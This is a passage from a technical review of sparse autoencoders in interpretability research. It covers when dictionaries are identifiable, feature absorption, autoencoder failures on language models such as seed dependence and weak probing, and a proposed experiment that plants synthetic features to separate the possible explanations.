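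These benchmarks show that an autoencoder can fail badly even when the assumptions hold, so a similar failure on a real model is weak evidence against the assumptions, although the benchmarks don't show that they hold in language models.

### When the data fit more than one dictionary

An autoencoder has to find both a dictionary and a code, the list of feature values for each activation. The code can be ambiguous even if the dictionary is known. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a condition that rules this out. If at most $k$ features are active and the overlap bound satisfies

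$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1},$$

then no two codes produce the same activation.

For the 34 features active on average in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, the limit on overlap is 0.015. By the Welch bound, at least one pair among 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions must overlap by 0.035 or more, so no arrangement could meet the condition. But codes can be unique without meeting it. If the directions are random, any 768 of them are almost certainly linearly independent. Two codes with 34 active features each involve at most 68 directions, so they cannot produce the same activation unless they are identical. The problem in this benchmark is therefore not that different codes produce exactly the same activation, though noise would make nearly identical codes hard to distinguish.

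Finding the dictionary is harder. Suppose there are two features with directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, only one of them is active at a time, and an autoencoder has three latents with directions

$$(0.71, 0.71), \qquad (0.71, -0.71), \qquad (-0.71, 0.71).$$

For the activation $(1, 0)$, the first two latents have value 0.71 and the third is zero, and their weighted sum is exactly $(1, 0)$. The first and third latents reconstruct $(0, 1)$ in the same way. The error is zero, although no latent matches either feature. Tang and colleagues warn about this kind of solution when they prove that zero loss does not guarantee recovering any true features.

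Sparsity can rule out the wrong dictionary, which uses two latents with a sum of 1.41 where the right one uses a single latent with value 1. A penalty on the sum of the latents would favour the right dictionary, as would a Top-k step with $k = 1$. With $k = 2$, both dictionaries would reconstruct the data perfectly, so the choice of $k$ can determine whether the true features can be identified from the data.

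Cui and colleagues prove that the best solution is unique, apart from the order of the latents, under these conditions:

- The autoencoder has exactly as many latents as there are features.
- No two feature directions have a positive overlap.
- The features are so rare that, in the limit, no more than one is active at a time.

Their autoencoder also uses the same directions for reading and writing, and has no offsets or sparsity penalty. The condition on overlaps limits the number of features, because a space with $d$ dimensions can hold at most $2d$ directions without positive overlaps. For the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, that limit is 8,192. The theorem therefore cannot cover a model with eight features per dimension, however rare the features are.

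Other conditions may be less demanding. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that a modified training algorithm recovers every feature when the data follow the paper's statistical model, even if there are more features than dimensions. The proof does not show how closely trained language models meet such conditions. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether autoencoders learn dictionaries that make their codes unique.

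If the loss doesn't determine a unique dictionary, outside information should help recover the true features. Tang and colleagues tested this with feature anchoring, which adds a penalty that pulls some latents towards known feature directions. On their synthetic benchmark, anchoring raised recovery of the remaining features from 84.9% to 87.6% for Top-k and from 84.8% to 89.4% for BatchTopK. They also tried it on CLIP, a model of images and text, using the average activation for each image class as a stand-in for a true feature. Recovery rose from 0% to about 24% with 30 anchors. These gains show that the ordinary training signal was insufficient, but not why. The anchors may have resolved an ambiguity in the loss, or helped training reach a solution that already had the lowest loss.

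### Feature absorption

Suppose an autoencoder has a latent that is active on words beginning with S. An auditor might use it to find all such words, but it is inactive on "short" because a more specific latent for "short" activates instead. Researchers call this feature absorption. It makes the latent's label misleading, and the error is hard to notice because the label is right on most words.

A small example shows how the sparsity penalty can cause feature absorption. Let "starts with S" have direction $(1, 0)$ and "is the word short" have direction $(0, 1)$. Most words beginning with S give the activation $(1, 0)$, but "short" has both features and gives $(1, 1)$. The autoencoder can learn the two true directions, or it can replace the second with $(0.71, 0.71)$, a combination of both.

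| Dictionary | Latents active on other S words | Latents active on "short" | Sum of latent values on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True directions | "Starts with S" | Both | 2 |
| With absorption | "Starts with S" | "Short" only | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every word perfectly. A one-pass encoder can produce the second result by reading the S latent along $(1, -1)$, which gives 1 on the other words and 0 on "short". Absorption lowers the penalty, so longer training would not fix it. In this example the assumptions are true, but the training objective favours the wrong dictionary.

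Tang and colleagues instead explain absorption as training getting stuck at a partial minimum. At such a point, changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the loss while the same latents stay active for the same features. Their simplest case has two perpendicular features and two latents. One latent responds to both features and outputs $(0.5, 0.5)$ for each, and the other is dead, meaning it never activates. That output is the best compromise for the shared latent, and the dead latent gets no gradient, so the loss stays at 1 although 0 is possible.

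They then consider hierarchies, such as dogs and dog breeds. They prove that if an encoder can have one latent that responds to every breed, it can also have one that responds to all breeds except, say, border collies, which get a latent of their own. According to the theory, training can stop at such an arrangement.

This account does not cover the "short" example. Tang and colleagues' simplified loss considers only inputs with one active feature, but "short" activates two, and absorption is favoured because the objective penalises using two latents. The remedy also depends on the explanation. If training is stuck at a partial minimum, restarting dead latents may help, but if the objective favours absorption, researchers have to change the objective.

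Matryoshka autoencoders weaken the incentive for absorption. They order their latents and are trained to reconstruct the activation from the first few alone, then from the first few dozen, and so on. If the "starts with S" latent is in the first group and the "short" latent is not, the first group's squared error on the word "short" is 2 when the "starts with S" latent is inactive and 1 when it is active. This may be one reason why Matryoshka autoencoders had the best latents in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark.

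### New combinations of familiar features

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) tests whether autoencoders still work when familiar features occur in new combinations. For example, the training data might pair feature 1 with feature 2 and feature 2 with feature 3, but never feature 1 with feature 3. A method can then do well in training by treating evidence of feature 2 as evidence of feature 1, but fail when features 1 and 3 appear together in the test.

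The artificial activations satisfied the linear representation hypothesis and had fewer dimensions than features. For each method, Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained a classifier on the recovered codes to predict whether feature 1 was above 0.5. They compared sparse autoencoders with FISTA, an algorithm that works out the code for each activation separately through repeated corrections. Depending on the test, FISTA used one of three dictionaries:

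- the true one
- one it had learned together with the codes
- one taken from a trained autoencoder

With the true dictionary, accuracy on new combinations was about 97% for every size tested, from 50 to 10,000 features. Superposition had therefore not destroyed the information, and a method given the directions could recover it. The autoencoders did much worse at recovering the features, and their codes were no better for classification than the raw activations.

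The encoder initially seems to be at fault, because it has to produce a code in a single pass, using weights fitted to the combinations in the training data. The paper's introduction attributes the failures to a "brittle, amortised encoder", where "amortised" means that one trained encoder replaces a separate calculation for each input. Vompa suggests a related reason, that one-pass encoders are subject to the limits on linear read-out described earlier, and proposes an encoder that corrects its code over several steps.

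However, Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude from a further experiment that learning the dictionary is the bottleneck. When they kept a trained autoencoder's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA, recovery hardly improved. Many of the learned directions were wrong, and no method of computing codes could make up for that.

The encoder may still be responsible for the poor dictionary. During training, the decoder learns directions that fit the codes it receives, so bad codes can lead to bad directions, and replacing the encoder afterwards does not correct them. In one experiment that supports this explanation, with 100 features in 47 dimensions and ten active at a time, FISTA learned a nearly perfect dictionary from about 1,000 examples, while autoencoders did worse even with more data. But the two methods also differ in how they update the dictionary, so the comparison does not isolate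 the encoder. With 5,000 features, the dictionary learned with FISTA was also poor, with an average similarity of about 0.25 to the true directions.

A more powerful encoder can even lead to worse latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested matching pursuit, which picks one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next. It reconstructed the activations best of all the methods, but its latents matched the true features poorly. As they reduced the number of dimensions, which increased the overlaps, its reconstructions improved while its latents got worse. When an encoder can reconstruct activations from wrong directions, the training loss does less to correct those directions.

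### Failures on language models

With a real model, nobody can compare the latents with a list of true features, so each known failure has several possible explanations.

**Unexplained error** is the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found in 2024 that a linear map from the original activation could predict about half of this error. Features missing from the dictionary would produce error of this kind. The contribution $z_i a_i$ of a missing feature $i$ remains in the error, and a linear map can predict it by estimating $z_i$ from the activation and multiplying it by $a_i$. The linearly predictable half is therefore compatible with the assumptions. A dense component of the activation, which Deng and colleagues proposed to model with a separate linear channel, is also compatible with them.

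The other half of the error is harder to interpret. It could come from features that aren't linear, but an encoder that wrongly switches latents on and off would also cause errors that no linear map can predict. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark kept the same dictionary and searched more carefully for each code, which reduced this part of the error only slightly. In the experiments with new combinations, too, improving the encoder after the dictionary was trained was not enough. The remaining explanations are a poor dictionary or a false assumption, and we can't tell which is right from the size of the error.

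**Dependence on the random seed** more directly challenges the idea that autoencoders find a network's own features. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting weights shared about 30% of their latents. If training always found a single true dictionary, all the latents should match.

But many features can be stable even when only a small share of latents match. If two autoencoders, each with 16,000 latents, both found all 1,000 true features in Tang and colleagues' benchmark but differed in their other latents, only about 6% of their latents would match. Curved features would also produce disagreement, because different runs could divide the same circle at different points. The assumption of one direction per feature would then be false, but the plane containing the circle would be the same in every run. Comparing latents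 one by one cannot distinguish these cases. Similar performance does not show that two dictionaries agree either, a point that *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes in its subtitle.

**Dependence on dictionary size** has a similar range of explanations. Leask and others showed in 2025 that larger dictionaries contain some latents with new information and others that replace latents in a smaller dictionary. They also trained an autoencoder on the decoder directions of another and found that many latents could be split further. For example, a latent for Einstein split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

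Sparsity helps explain this. If those three features are perpendicular and each has value 1, representing Einstein with them takes three latents whose values sum to 3. A single latent pointing along their sum has the value $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, so using it lowers the penalty if the dictionary has room for it. The network might also have a separate direction for Einstein that later layers use, as in Bushnaq's example of animals and attributes. We cannot tell from the activations alone whether Einstein is a feature or a frequent combination of features.

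Random baselines mainly cast doubt on how researchers evaluate autoencoders. If nearly random dictionaries can score almost as well as trained ones, as in the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues mentioned in the previous section, a good score cannot show that a trained dictionary has found the network's features. Favourable scores therefore give the linear representation hypothesis less support than they seem to, though this is not evidence that the features don't exist.

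Of these failures, synthetic tests reproduce **weak probing results** most clearly. Kantamneni and others reported in 2025 that classifiers trained on autoencoder latents did not consistently outperform ordinary methods that used the raw activations. Some disadvantage is expected because an autoencoder computes its latents from the activation, so it can lose information but not add any. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark, latents also did worse than probes, even though every feature was linear.

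Barin-Pacela and colleagues replied by repeating the test on eight text-classification tasks with FISTA. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Model | Autoencoder latents | Raw activations | FISTA with a learned dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 94.63% | 95.62% | 95.79% |

FISTA did better than the autoencoder on all eight tasks for Gemma, so the autoencoder was losing information that another sparse method kept. FISTA's lead over the raw activations was only about 0.2 percentage points, too small to show that it had found the model's true features. The tests also used familiar kinds of text and held out no combinations of features, so they don't show whether FISTA's advantage on new combinations carries over to language models.

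Tang and colleagues provide some evidence that ordinary training does not reach the best available solution on a real model. They trained autoencoders with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B and restarted latents that had stopped responding. This gave a lower loss than a run without restarts. But a lower loss does not guarantee better latents. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, Matryoshka autoencoders had the best latents despite relatively poor reconstruction.

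### Assumptions built into the architecture

An autoencoder may also fail because of an assumption built into its own design. Hindupur and others argued in 2025 that every encoder assumes something about how features are arranged, so changing the architecture can reveal some features and hide others.

A ReLU latent is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so it suits a feature that a single threshold can separate from everything else, but not one that occupies the middle of a range. A Top-k latent is active only when its reading is among the k largest. If the encoder has no offsets, doubling an activation doubles every reading and leaves the selection unchanged. Such an encoder cannot use the strength of an activation to select latents, so it relies on features having different directions.

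Top-k also assumes that every input has about the same number of features. With $k = 10$, a token with only two features may activate eight unnecessary latents, while a token with 20 features loses at least ten of them. The linear representation hypothesis may still hold for both tokens. BatchTopK relaxes this assumption by limiting the total number of active latents across a batch instead of the number for each input.

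The independence assumption discussed earlier is another example. Mencattini and colleagues built an autoencoder for images, designed on the assumption that neighbouring patches share features. On synthetic data with known dictionaries, it recovered features better than standard autoencoders in 288 of 300 settings, partly because the data had the same kind of spatial structure it was designed for. But every activation was still a sparse sum of directions, and the standard autoencoders did worse because they rely on the independence assumption, which is not part of the linear representation hypothesis.

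The failure of one architecture therefore doesn't justify rejecting linear features. If several architectures with different built-in assumptions all fail on the same property, it becomes more plausible that the features are not linear, though a shared weakness in training could also explain the failures.

### Separating the explanations on a real model

To find out why an autoencoder misses features in a language model, an experimenter could plant artificial features among the real ones. The experimenter would first choose a few hundred properties that people can label, such as "is in French", and estimate each one's direction and strength. Each property would then get an artificial twin, which the experimenter would plant by adding a vector to some of the recorded activations. The vector's direction would be fixed, and its strength would vary over the same range as the real property's.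 The twins would also match the real properties in how often they occur, which of them occur together and how much their directions overlap.

The twins satisfy the linear representation hypothesis by construction, but the autoencoder has to find them amid the complications of real activations. The experimenter would train autoencoders with several random seeds on the altered activations. A second set of runs would start with the twins' true directions in the dictionary and let training change them.

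| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Ordinary runs find the twins but miss the real properties | The real properties are not stored as fixed directions |
| Ordinary runs miss the twins, and runs that start from the true directions keep them and reach a lower loss | Training fails to find the best dictionary |
| Ordinary runs miss the twins, and the other runs keep them but reach the same loss | The data and the loss do not single out one dictionary |
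| Ordinary runs miss the twins, and the other runs abandon them as the loss falls | The training objective favours a different dictionary |

The first result would need a further check, because the experimenter's estimates of the real directions could be wrong. An estimate is less likely to be wrong if adding the direction to the model's activations on a text without the property changes the output as expected, and if the same direction works across different kinds of text. The third result would also be uncertain if the losses varied a lot between seeds.

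The experimenter could test the one-pass encoder separately by keeping the dictionary that contains the twins' directions and comparing the encoder with FISTA on activations for which the twins' true values are known. If FISTA recovers the values and the encoder doesn't, the encoder causes the failure. Some of the twins should occur in combinations that are absent from the training data, because Barin-Pacela and colleagues found the largest failures on such combinations.

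The same method can test for absorption. The experimenter would plant a feature that occurs only when a broader one is present, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S", and check whether the broader feature's latent fails to activate when the narrower feature appears. The experimenter could also vary how often the narrower feature occurs to measure how common a word has to be before the broader latent stops activating on it.
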